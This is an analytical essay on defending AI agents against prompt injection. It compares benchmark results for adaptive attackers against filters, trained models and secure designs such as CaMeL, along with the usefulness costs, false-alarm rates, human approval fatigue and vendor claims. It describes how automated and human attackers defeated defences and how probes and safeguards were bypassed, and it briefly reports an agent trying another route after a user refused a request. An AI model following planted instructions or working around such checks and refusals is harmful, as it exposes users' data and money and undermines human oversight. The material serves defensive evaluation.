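The companies that run agents hold the most useful records. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft could publish how many agent sessions encountered planted instructions, how often the agent followed them, and how often another safeguard blocked the resulting action. Google already notifies Workspace users when it blocks an attack, so it should be able to count at least some attacks. Human reviewers would need to check a sample of the detections, because even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. They would also need to check some sessions that raised no alarm, to estimate how many attacks the filter missed.

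Payment companies could measure financial harm. Under Google's payment protocol, banks and card networks receive a record showing when an agent was involved in a purchase. They could compare dispute rates for those purchases and ordinary ones, then investigate a sample of the disputes to separate planted instructions from simple mistakes. For cryptocurrency scams, researchers can look for payments of the exact amount requested, as Zscaler did.

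A convincing report of an individual attack would include the planted text, proof that it entered the agent's context window, the tool call that followed and the resulting loss. It would also need to rule out other causes, such as a stolen password or an error the agent would have made anyway.

Some site owners may already know how often visiting agents follow instructions planted on their pages. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections designed to expose AI visitors, for example by asking them to open a special page. The site's logs would record each visit to that page, which could mean that an agent had followed the planted instruction. If these owners pooled their logs, researchers could estimate how often agents in ordinary use follow such instructions, without attacking anyone.

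## Whether trained models and filters hold against attackers who adapt

Most of the planted text that researchers have found on public web pages is crude, and the models they tested ignored nearly all of it. A criminal who wants one company's files would take more trouble, and could keep revising the attack until it worked. People who rely on trained models and filters can point to very low attack success rates, such as Fable 5.1's 0.1% for a single attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark of fixed attacks. People who prefer secure system designs reply that a low rate on known attacks may not hold against an attacker who keeps trying.

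### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the filters it broke was Google's Model Armor.

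The team used four kinds of attacker. Each repeatedly proposed text, scored how close it came to working, and revised the best candidates.

- **Gradient attacks** calculate from a model's internal numbers which words to change. They need access to the model's inner workings, and the team found them unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that come closest to working. The team ran 32 sessions of five tries for each target.
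- **Search** has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, using comments and scores from a second model.
- **People** competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 took part.

For each defence, the team picked the attackers it thought most likely to win. The table gives the best automated result.

| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
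| RPO | Adds protective wording that a computer has optimised | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injection | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's answer to the attacker's | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful requests | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
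| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed every time |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, and the others protect against prompt injection. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the team didn't use the same tests for all of them.

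AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time, while the search attacker succeeded 96% of the time. Most of the rise probably came from finding new attacks, though having more tries could explain part of it. If each try had an independent 2% chance, about 160 tries would give a 96% chance of success, even if the attacker learnt nothing. But repeated tries are not independent, because a model that has learnt to ignore an old attack will usually ignore it on the 160th try too.

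Better engineering may not fix the filters, because many of the attack texts that got through looked like routine office notes, with no obvious attempt to override the user. A filter could have caught them only by also flagging a lot of harmless text. Keeping the defence secret didn't help much. The search attacker beat MELON 76% of the time without details of how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with them.

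The human contestants beat all 40 of their challenges. On a selection of scenarios that both attempted, the search attacker succeeded in 69%, while the people together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the people because it pools the successes of hundreds of them, but it means that a defence can stop a good automated attacker and still fail against a person.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much it would take. Their search attacker also saw the filters' confidence scores, which a company wouldn't normally show to strangers. They didn't test any defence like CaMeL, which five of them had helped to design. So although the study badly weakens the case for relying on these models and filters, it doesn't show that a secure design would do better against the same attackers.

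### How defenders have answered

Nobody seems to have successfully defended the original near-zero figures. Those who replied to the study mostly accept its result and argue about what follows from it. Anthropic cites the study in its own warning about static tests.

Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters are easy to add and can still block unsophisticated attackers. This matters if most attackers are unsophisticated, as the surveys of the public web suggest.

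A second reply is that the study tested the wrong kind of training. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign were trained on attacks prepared in advance. Researchers who tried this with image-recognition models found that it quickly failed against new attacks. Those models gained some real protection from training that searched for fresh attacks as the model learnt, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search. The study did not cover CODEL or GPT-Red, which both use this second kind of training with language models.

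A third is to automate the repairs. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, agree that no fixed set of filters and rules will last. Their system, HARD, collects runs in which an attack succeeded or the agent failed at its task. A language model works out which part of the defence was at fault, and another rewrites that part while changing as little as possible. Indirect injection attacks that HARD had not learnt from succeeded only 1.0% of the time. However, the team tested adaptive attackers only on direct injection, where the attacker is the user, so the results don't show whether HARD can keep ahead of a stranger who keeps rewriting a planted email. HARD also learns from failures, so private data may already have leaked by the time it repairs the defence.

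### Gray Swan's trained attacker

The best public figures on commercial models come from Shade, a tool Gray Swan built to attack coding agents. It combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then used it to make 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer ones. Gray Swan has since built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

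In September 2026 Anthropic published results for both versions. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with and without Anthropic's probes. All the models used extended reasoning.

| Model | Older attacker | Older attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
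| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but it was the worst of the four models against the stronger one. Only the attacker had changed, so a buyer who chose a model from the older test would have learnt very little about how it would do a few months later.

The probes helped a good deal on three of the models. On Fable 5.1 they stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. At the average success rates, an attacker would need about eight tries with the probes, compared with about two without them. The extra tries are a real obstacle only if each failure might raise an alarm.

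Fable 5.1 did far better when it operated a computer through the screen. Across 14 scenarios, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), and the probes did not change this rate. But the stronger attacker is a coding attacker, so the figure may hold up no better than Opus 5's 2.68% did. On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, computer use had been Fable 5.1's weakest area and coding one of its strongest, so which area looks weakest can evidently depend on the attacker.

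### Breaches cluster in weak scenarios

Without the probes, the older attacker broke Fable 5.1 in only 31 of the 40 scenarios, although independent attempts at its average rate would almost certainly have broken them all. The gap is wider with the probes on. At 2.05% per attempt, the chance that a scenario withstands all 200 is

(1 − 0.0205)^200 ≈ 0.016

so about 39 of the 40 should have fallen, and only 18 did. Within those 18, about 4.6% of attempts succeeded on average. In the other 22, none did.

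Some tasks probably make an agent easier to attack. Installing software, for instance, normally involves running unfamiliar commands, while correcting a spelling mistake does not. Defenders can identify the vulnerable tasks and remove permissions or require approval for them. A company can't treat the average across tasks as its own risk, because its agent might spend all day on one of the vulnerable ones.

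However, a scenario that withstands one attacker isn't necessarily safe. Nine of the 40 scenarios withstood the older attacker when the probes were off. The stronger attacker broke all but two of the 40, including at least seven of those nine.

### Attacks that succeeded through an older model

Every successful attack by the stronger version on Fable 5.1 was on a request that Claude Opus 4.8 answered in its place. Opus 4.8 takes over when Fable 5.1's safeguard against hacking flags a request. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test, presumably because planted attacks on coding agents often look like hacking. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked.

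These figures imply that roughly 89% of the attempts that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded. The older attacker's results show the same effect. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded, compared with none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled. (Fable 5 and Opus 5 are different, because the stronger attacker also beat those models directly.) In the browser test, too, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came after a switch to an older model.

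The safeguard had already removed the attacks that looked most like hacking, which may also have been the ones most likely to work. The results from the remaining 2,826 are therefore not enough to show that Fable 5.1 itself had almost solved the problem. Testing Fable 5.1 with the safeguard turned off would answer this, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking safeguards on, as part of tighter security around its more capable models.

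The combined rate matters most to someone using the product. A safeguard against misuse by the user had exposed the user to injection. The obvious fix is to pass flagged requests only to a model that resists injection at least as well as the original model, or to decline them. Anthropic says it is working on how its safeguards interact.

Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which it says did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt injection test it reported. That would not be reassuring if Opus 5.5 only matched Opus 5 against the stronger attacker.

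### Whether real attackers have this much access

Anthropic replies that criminals usually can't practise on their target as Shade does, or make 200 attempts without risking detection. It calls the stronger version a "highly permissive threat model" and regards its high success rates as a stress test rather than a forecast. But it plans to make that version its main coding test.

The point about practice is fair for a private company's agent, because a stranger can't see its rules and tools. It is weaker for public software projects, where anyone can copy the files and run the same coding agent on them, and failures on the attacker's own machine don't alert the victim. MemGhost's emails worked after practice on an imitation of a personal agent, which suggests that the copy doesn't have to be exact.

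In one respect Shade had less access than a criminal could get, because Gray Swan trained it on earlier Claude models and did not retrain it on Fable 5.1. A criminal can subscribe to the current product and practise on that. The 56.87% figure is therefore not an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve, although it is probably too high as an estimate for a typical attack.

### When more practice attacks produce a weaker agent

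If attackers keep improving, developers can keep collecting their attacks and training on them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) shows how this can go wrong. It compared two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which use reinforcement learning to generate attacks. Each tool attacked a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

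The team then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three kinds of attack they hadn't seen. In its worst result, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the attacker's instructions in 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

This was a small test. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and that the team had chosen the 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. Zorz and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The larger collection did worse in three of the four combinations, but the difference was only one or two tasks in every combination except the first. The results also did not show that training on the larger collection was worse than no training.

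They attribute this to the tools repeating the same tricks. Once a tool finds one that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by reusing it on the next task. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these are based on wording, so a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. The agent then trains on thousands of versions of a few ideas and remains vulnerable to attacks based on other ideas.

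To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked, and reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two rounds.

The team's own tool pays the attacker extra for new strategies. If E is how fully the known strategies explain an attack, the extra reward is

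1 − E if the attack succeeds, and 0 if it fails

A successful attack therefore earns almost nothing extra if it copies an old trick, and close to 1 if it is new. This tool eventually scored about 0.60. It also collected the most attacks of the three, 8,299, and agents trained on them had the lowest worst-case rate in all four combinations. So a large collection does no harm in itself. A developer who reports training on thousands of successful attacks should also say how many different strategies those attacks use.

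The same problem might help explain why GPT-6 Astra improved so much more on OpenAI's own injection test than on Gray Swan's. OpenAI hasn't published a count of strategies that would let outsiders check how varied GPT-Red's attacks are.

He and colleagues also tested their complete method, which adds a new way of training the defender, against two search attackers with about 250 tries per task. The rates below are for the more successful attacker.

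| Model | Before this training | After it | Rival training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% | – |

Attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, succeeded in 37 of the 40 tasks even though the model already had instruction-hierarchy training. After the new training, they succeeded in four. This is the study's best evidence that training can withstand an attacker who keeps trying.

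But the attackers were fairly weak. Both relied on a small language model to rewrite their attacks, and neither had instructions tailored to the new defence. This matters a lot, because the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign was only 12.5% in this test, while Nasr and colleagues beat the same defence 96% of the time. Part of the gap may have other causes, since the two tests used different tasks and perhaps different versions of the model, and an 8-billion-parameter model may sometimes fail at the attacker's task because it isn't very capable. Even so, there is no good reason to expect the new method's 10% to hold against the attackers Nasr and colleagues used.

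### A test that would settle the question

A decisive test would have to answer the objections from both sides. Gray Swan could address Anthropic's complaint about practice by training its attacker on half of the scenarios and testing it on the other half. It could address the opposite complaint by training the attacker against the current product instead of earlier models, telling it how the defence works, and giving skilled people the same chance. Each safeguard, including the switch to an older model, should be on in some runs and off in others to show which ones stopped the attacks.

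The testers should report a curve instead of a single rate, showing the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries, and what those tries cost. If the curve levels off at a few per cent, the defence holds against that attacker. If it keeps climbing towards 100%, the defence only delays the attacker. The testers should also record when an ordinary monitoring system would have detected the attack, and draw a second curve that counts only the scenarios broken before that point. If Anthropic's argument about detection is right, the second curve will stay low.

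The same attackers should then attack an agent built like CaMeL or FIDES as it does the same tasks. Their designers predict that extra tries won't help an attacker break a rule that ordinary code enforces, though they may help with harms that the rules allow, such as a false summary. An attack should therefore count as successful if it harms the user, whether or not it breaks a rule.

Even this test couldn't prove that a defence is safe. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most fail to show that a defence is broken. A stronger attacker may appear later, as one did for Opus 5.

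## What secure designs and human approval cost in usefulness

Designs such as CaMeL can enforce rules that a hijacked model cannot break, but most agents on sale still rely mainly on model training and filters, partly because stronger protection often interferes with the agent's work. A strict design may prevent an agent from finishing a task, a filter may block a harmless page, and an approval step takes the user's time and attention. If a protection annoys people enough, they switch it off, which leaves them less secure.

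### Tasks lost to strict designs

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the simulated environment that researchers most often use to measure how many tasks an agent can no longer complete once a defence is added. It has 97 user tasks set in an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, each with made-up data and working tools. Short programs check whether the agent completed each task, such as paying the right bill, and whether the attacker got what they wanted. Pairing every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting gives 629 attack cases. Testers usually report the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attack cases in which the attacker succeeds.

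CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in its designers' own tests, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That seven-point loss is small for such strong protection, but later tests by other researchers found larger losses.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on 112 tasks about looking after industrial equipment, in which one agent directs four specialists. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The team had set no security policies, so the loss came from the rest of the design. Most failures happened because CaMeL has to write its plan before it sees any data. Sometimes a specialist couldn't find the dates the user had asked about and returned figures for other dates, and the fixed plan continued with those figures. The smaller loss for stronger models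 suggests that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning.

The policies also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. It succeeded in 32 of the 48 runs with the policies off and in 18 with them on. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the team was comparing CaMeL with its own system. But the result was similar with a second model, and a different system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 when its developers turned them on.

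AgentDojo also makes fixed plans look better than they are, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 longer tasks that all require such a change, covering shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task also includes an outside instruction that the agent needs to follow, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. The table gives results for GPT-4o, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is a separate model.

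| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack cases that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| ROPE | 45.0% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

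The tool filter makes the agent choose its tools before it reads anything from outside, then removes the other tools. DRIFT predicts the agent's steps from the user's request and has a language model judge any departure from them. The ROPE figures come from Ma and colleagues, who scored a few of the attacks slightly differently.

Li and colleagues chose tasks that nobody can fully plan in advance, so CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance, was bound to struggle. Its score of zero doesn't mean it would fail at most of what people ask agents to do. The loss in ordinary use depends on how many everyday requests are like AgentDyn's tasks and how many are like AgentDojo's, and neither test measures that mix.

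Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical defence, since Meta-SecAlign kept most of its usefulness. But they tested it with a fixed attack, and it did far worse against the adaptive attackers that Nasr and colleagues used.

### Designs that recover some of the loss

Agents using ROPE, which checks only where sensitive details came from, completed 59% to 84% as many AgentDyn tasks as undefended agents, depending on the model. ROPE needs a strong model to adapt its rules to each request. When Ma and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with each of three cheaper models for this step, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 20.0% to 23.3% of tasks, down from 36.7%, and more attacks succeeded. Three of ROPE's five authors also helped write AgentDyn, so an independent test would be useful.

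Agents using ROPE failed 215 of 411 harmless tasks across AgentDyn and part of AgentDojo, but ROPE had blocked an action in only 96 of those failures. In 83 of those 96, the detail the agent needed appeared only in text that an attacker could have written.

For example, a user asks an agent to collect an electricity bill from the supplier's website and pay it. ROPE blocks the payment because the supplier's account number appears only on the bill, where ROPE cannot distinguish it from a number inserted by an attacker. The user could avoid this by including the account number in the request, but then the agent saves them less work.

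Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, rehearses each plan on made-up data so it can correct its mistakes before touching a real account. Its planning model can also mark certain outside data as trusted in advance for a particular task. With its policies on, Randori succeeded in 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL. When the team removed the ability to trust outside data, successes fell from 36 to 30 on one model and from 31 to 26 on another.

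That power also explains the only two attacks that succeeded against Randori. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori accepts this risk, which ROPE avoids, and can therefore complete some tasks that ROPE would refuse. Every design faces this choice when the user lets a decision depend on a document that a stranger may have written.

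Losses in usefulness that come only from a fixed plan are easier to avoid. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which lets the agent decide its steps as it goes and checks the agent's code before running it. TACIT completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and stopped every attack but one, in which the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a planted review. This suggests an agent can be secure without a fixed plan. AgentDojo has too few tasks that require replanning to show how much more useful the extra freedom makes the agent.

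### False alarms

Because attacks are rare, even a good filter can raise far more false alarms than true ones. The survey of the public web by Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on roughly one page in 100,000. Suppose a good filter catches 99% of affected pages and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones (these figures are invented). In 10 million pages, about 100 are affected, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags about 100,000 ordinary pages, or about a thousand for each affected page it catches.

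More generally, let p be the share of pages that are affected, t the share of affected pages that the filter catches, and f the share of ordinary pages that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

which here is about 0.1%. Catching every affected page would hardly change this. Cutting f from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to about ten for each true one, which a person could perhaps review.

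The real ratio is worse, because only about 1% of the planted text in the survey was attempted data theft or a hostile command. If only those count as true alarms, it is nearer 100,000 to one.

The share of false alarms can be much lower where attacks are more common. If one in every 1,000 emails from unknown senders contained an attack (also an invented figure), the same filter would raise about ten false alarms for each real attack it caught. A company could therefore run a strict filter on those emails and a more lenient one on messages between colleagues. A filter can also give a risk score instead of a yes or no, so that a medium score only adds a warning and a very high one blocks the content.

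Checking actions raises fewer false alarms than filtering pages because most pages never lead to a risky action. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 ordinary pages and sends data or spends money after 1,000 of them. Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in the company's tests. At that rate, it would raise four false alarms, compared with the page filter's thousand. Planted text that the model ignored wouldn't trigger an alarm either. But the check comes only after the agent has read the page, and it can miss attacks too.

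Few academic tests report false alarms per page, but they do show how much filters can reduce the number of tasks agents complete. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that the detector they tried on AgentDojo had too many false positives. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a detector cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed under attack from about 61% to 32%. On AgentDyn, ProtectAI and PIGuard stopped almost all work even when nobody was attacking, because they couldn't distinguish useful instructions from hostile ones.

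PromptGuard 2 did not lower the share of tasks completed on AgentDyn when there was no attack, but under attack the share fell to 20.8%. If the filter detects an injection anywhere in a tool's result, it discards the whole result, including the information the user wanted. An attacker who can't hijack such an agent can still stop it working by planting a line that triggers the filter.

A false alarm reduces an agent's usefulness much less if the agent can carry on. Argus stops a suspicious command but leaves the agent running, and Kashyap and colleagues report task utility of 96.8% to 98.4% across their four models, despite frequent false alarms on one of them.

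### How well people review requests

Another option is to let the user decide. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, however, testers missed most of the dangerous ones. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of approval requests, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness, since nearly everything a coding agent asks to do is harmless.

Other studies also found that people approve requests without really reviewing them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the limit. A refusal is more useful if the software blocks the outcome, such as publishing a file, and not just one command.

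*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For example, permission to run a project's setup script looks routine, but it allows whatever code is inside the script. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

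### Asking only before irreversible actions

If people stop reading approval requests after the fiftieth, software could ask them far less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one way to do this by sorting actions according to how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest.

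*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that already works much like this. Its agent can edit files in the user's project without asking, but it must ask before changing anything else in the user's home directory, because a change to its own settings there could give it more permissions. It must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

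A sandbox can remove many of the remaining requests. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026). The paper also says that screening actions by risk promises few interruptions and high security, but that no commercial product had adopted it. Auto mode, however, seems to be such a product.

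*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval designs on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. Agents completed all of them with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. A person could read that many, but the approvers were simulated, so the test did not measure whether people would. When only large payments needed approval, an attacker could avoid it by splitting one payment into smaller ones. This always worked until the researchers added a limit on the total.

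Asking for approval less often may still not be enough. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired. Each request also has to show what will happen, such as which files will leave the company and who will receive them. People could also review results instead of commands. One system compared in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), YoloFS, blocks no actions and instead holds the agent's file changes for the user to inspect. That works for files, but not for emails the agent has already sent.

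### Coding, shopping and company mail

A coding agent takes hundreds of small steps, and programmers can reverse most of them with the tools they already use to track changes. It also has to replan whenever a test fails. A fixed plan or frequent approvals would therefore make it less useful. A sandbox with a filter on actions would suit it better, with a person deciding when to publish code, change a live system or use a secret key. At auto mode's measured rate, a false alarm would interrupt about one checked action in 250, and the agent can often find another way to proceed.

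Requiring approval adds little work for a shopping agent's user, because the payment may be the only important action. A single screen can show the item, price, seller and delivery address, which the user probably wants to see anyway. Blocking every suspicious product page would reduce the agent's usefulness more, since it might miss the best offer. Approval won't reveal that a planted review influenced the agent's choice, but the user can usually return a bad purchase.

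The company mailbox agent is the hardest of the three to protect without making it much less useful. It reads strangers' messages all day, often with nobody watching, and a leak can't be undone. If a company receives 10,000 outside emails a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% would hold up 100 messages, some of them from customers. Requiring approval for every reply would remove much of the benefit of having the agent. A reasonable compromise is to let it sort and summarise mail, draft replies, and send routine answers that contain no private data, but require approval before it sends private data outside the company or acts on payment details found in an email. This would slow some legitimate requests, including many like the electricity bill.

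Better measurements could show whether these compromises are right. With their users' permission, companies that run agents could sample real requests at random and count how many need a new plan partway through or depend on details from an unverified source. They could then give a stricter design to a randomly chosen group of customers and compare that group with the others on tasks finished, time taken and how many people switch the protection off. For filters, they should publish the number of false alarms per working day and how each one affected the user.

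Anthropic's experiment with planted commands would be worth repeating on people's own projects, with one group asked to approve every action and another asked to approve only irreversible ones. If the second group catches most of the dangerous requests, asking less often improves security. If it still misses four out of five, companies will have to rely on software-enforced limits for agents' most damaging actions, even though those limits will make some useful tasks fail.

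## Whether buyers can verify what vendors claim

A company that wants to protect its agents usually has to choose a product using the vendor's own figures, because it can't look inside the product and few companies have staff who could attack it properly. Often the vendor also measured the threat. Cisco, for example, publishes an annual report on AI security and sells AI Defense, a set of protections for AI systems. In slides from its customer conference, Cisco (2026) describes one team that both researches new attacks and advises on AI Defense.

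Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested closed models against single-message attacks and longer conversations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that single messages succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time across 15 models, and conversations between 7.9% and 88.3%. The two tests also ranked the models differently. The attackers messaged the models directly, so these rates don't carry over to attacks planted in emails. But in Gray Swan's coding test, Claude Opus 5 also went from one of the best models to the worst when only the attacker changed. A vendor who chooses the attacker therefore has a lot of control over the score.

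Vendors' interests can be hard to see by the time their research reaches a buyer. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) credits a non-profit, the Cloud Security Alliance, with a survey in which 92% of security professionals were worried about AI agents, but the survey on the Alliance's site was the work of Darktrace, a security vendor. The same site republished Woo's *2026 State of AI Security* (2026), which uses data that Orca Security's product collected from more than 1,200 organisations. Vendors also back OWASP's project on AI risks. Trend Micro is a gold sponsor, according to its own *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*. Sponsorship doesn't show that a vendor influenced the rankings, but a buyer should know about it.

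### What each kind of product promises

Vendors use "protection" to mean several things. Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained* promotes a product that looks for the consequences of a hijacking, such as stolen data, without needing to recognise the planted text. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* uses OWASP's list to present separate products for finding a company's AI systems, protecting them in use and attacking them to find flaws. The table shows what a buyer could ask for in each part of the market.

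| Category | Examples | Typical claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude, GPT | Resists planted instructions | Results against adaptive attackers who practised on the current version |
| Filter | Prompt Shields, Model Armor | Detects and blocks injections | Missed attacks and false alarms on the buyer's own kind of data |
| Isolation | Claude Code's sandbox, Docker's MCP Gateway | Contains a hijacked agent | Failed escapes by testers who control the agent |
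| Identity | Entra Agent ID, Cross App Access | Limits each agent's access | A full list of what a hijacked agent could still reach |
| Monitoring | Vectra AI's detection product | Spots a hijacked agent quickly | Time from a staged attack to an alarm, and false alarms per day |
| Testing | Gray Swan, Palo Alto Networks' AI Red Teaming | Finds weaknesses before criminals do | Serious flaws that other testers had missed |

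Isolation and identity controls are the easiest to check because testing them doesn't take a clever injection. The buyer's staff can order the agent to do something forbidden, such as opening the payroll file, and see whether the control stops it. Filters and models are much harder to check because the result depends on the tester's skill.

Some numbers on vendors' pages are goals rather than results. Obsidian Security's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents* recommends detecting an injection attempt in under 15 minutes and keeping false positives below 2%, but it doesn't report that the company's own product meets these targets.

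Buyers can run a first check for free with open-source tools for attacking AI systems, such as Garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, which a guide from OWASP lists and rates. A product that does badly against these tools is a poor choice, but doing well is only weak evidence that it works, because the vendor can prepare for the test with the same tools.

### Specialists bought by larger companies

Large security companies have bought many of the specialists in this market. Cisco announced in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence, which tested and protected AI models. It used the company's technology in AI Defense the following January. Palo Alto Networks announced in April 2025 that it would buy Protect AI, and brought the company's technology into Prisma AIRS, its range of AI security products. Check Point announced in September 2025 that it would buy Lakera and build its AI security work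 around it.

Vendors have also bought some well-known research teams. Snyk, which sells security tools to programmers, bought Invariant Labs, the company behind the WhatsApp demonstration. Cato Networks bought Aim Security, whose researchers found EchoLeak.

An acquisition can give a specialist vendor more money and attack data, but it also makes earlier test results harder to use. Protect AI's filter did badly against Nasr and colleagues' attacks and on AgentDyn, but those tests used a classifier that anyone could download. They don't show how well Prisma AIRS works today, and an outsider can't tell how much of the old classifier it still contains. A buyer should ask for results on the exact version for sale.

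### Tracing the 73% figure

Many articles about prompt injection report that 73% of AI systems in use are vulnerable to it, but they disagree about where the figure comes from. Elad (2026), in *Prompt Injection Statistics 2026*, credits Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*. SoftwareSeni also credits Cisco, and adds that the type of model made no difference. Vectra AI credits OWASP, while Intelligibberish (2026) credits Vectra. AppSec Santa credits SQ Magazine, which published Elad's article, so an article that repeated the figure is now cited as a source for it.

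Cisco's 2026 report can't be the original source of the 73% figure. orchestrator-dev's *The Hidden Attack Surface* (2026) used it on 10 January without crediting anyone, and according to Intelligibberish's *The Agentic AI Security Crisis* (2026), Cisco released its report in late February. Cisco's own summary of the report gives results from a survey, in which 83% of organisations had planned to use AI agents and 29% felt ready to do so securely. The summary doesn't mention 73% or an audit of systems in use.

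OWASP is an unlikely source too. OWASP (2024) based its 2025 list of risks on brainstorming, voting and feedback from people who work in the field. The list's entry on prompt injection describes attacks and remedies but doesn't estimate how many systems are vulnerable. ENERGENAI credits OWASP's 2026 list instead, but its article was online by March, and OWASP didn't publish that list until August.

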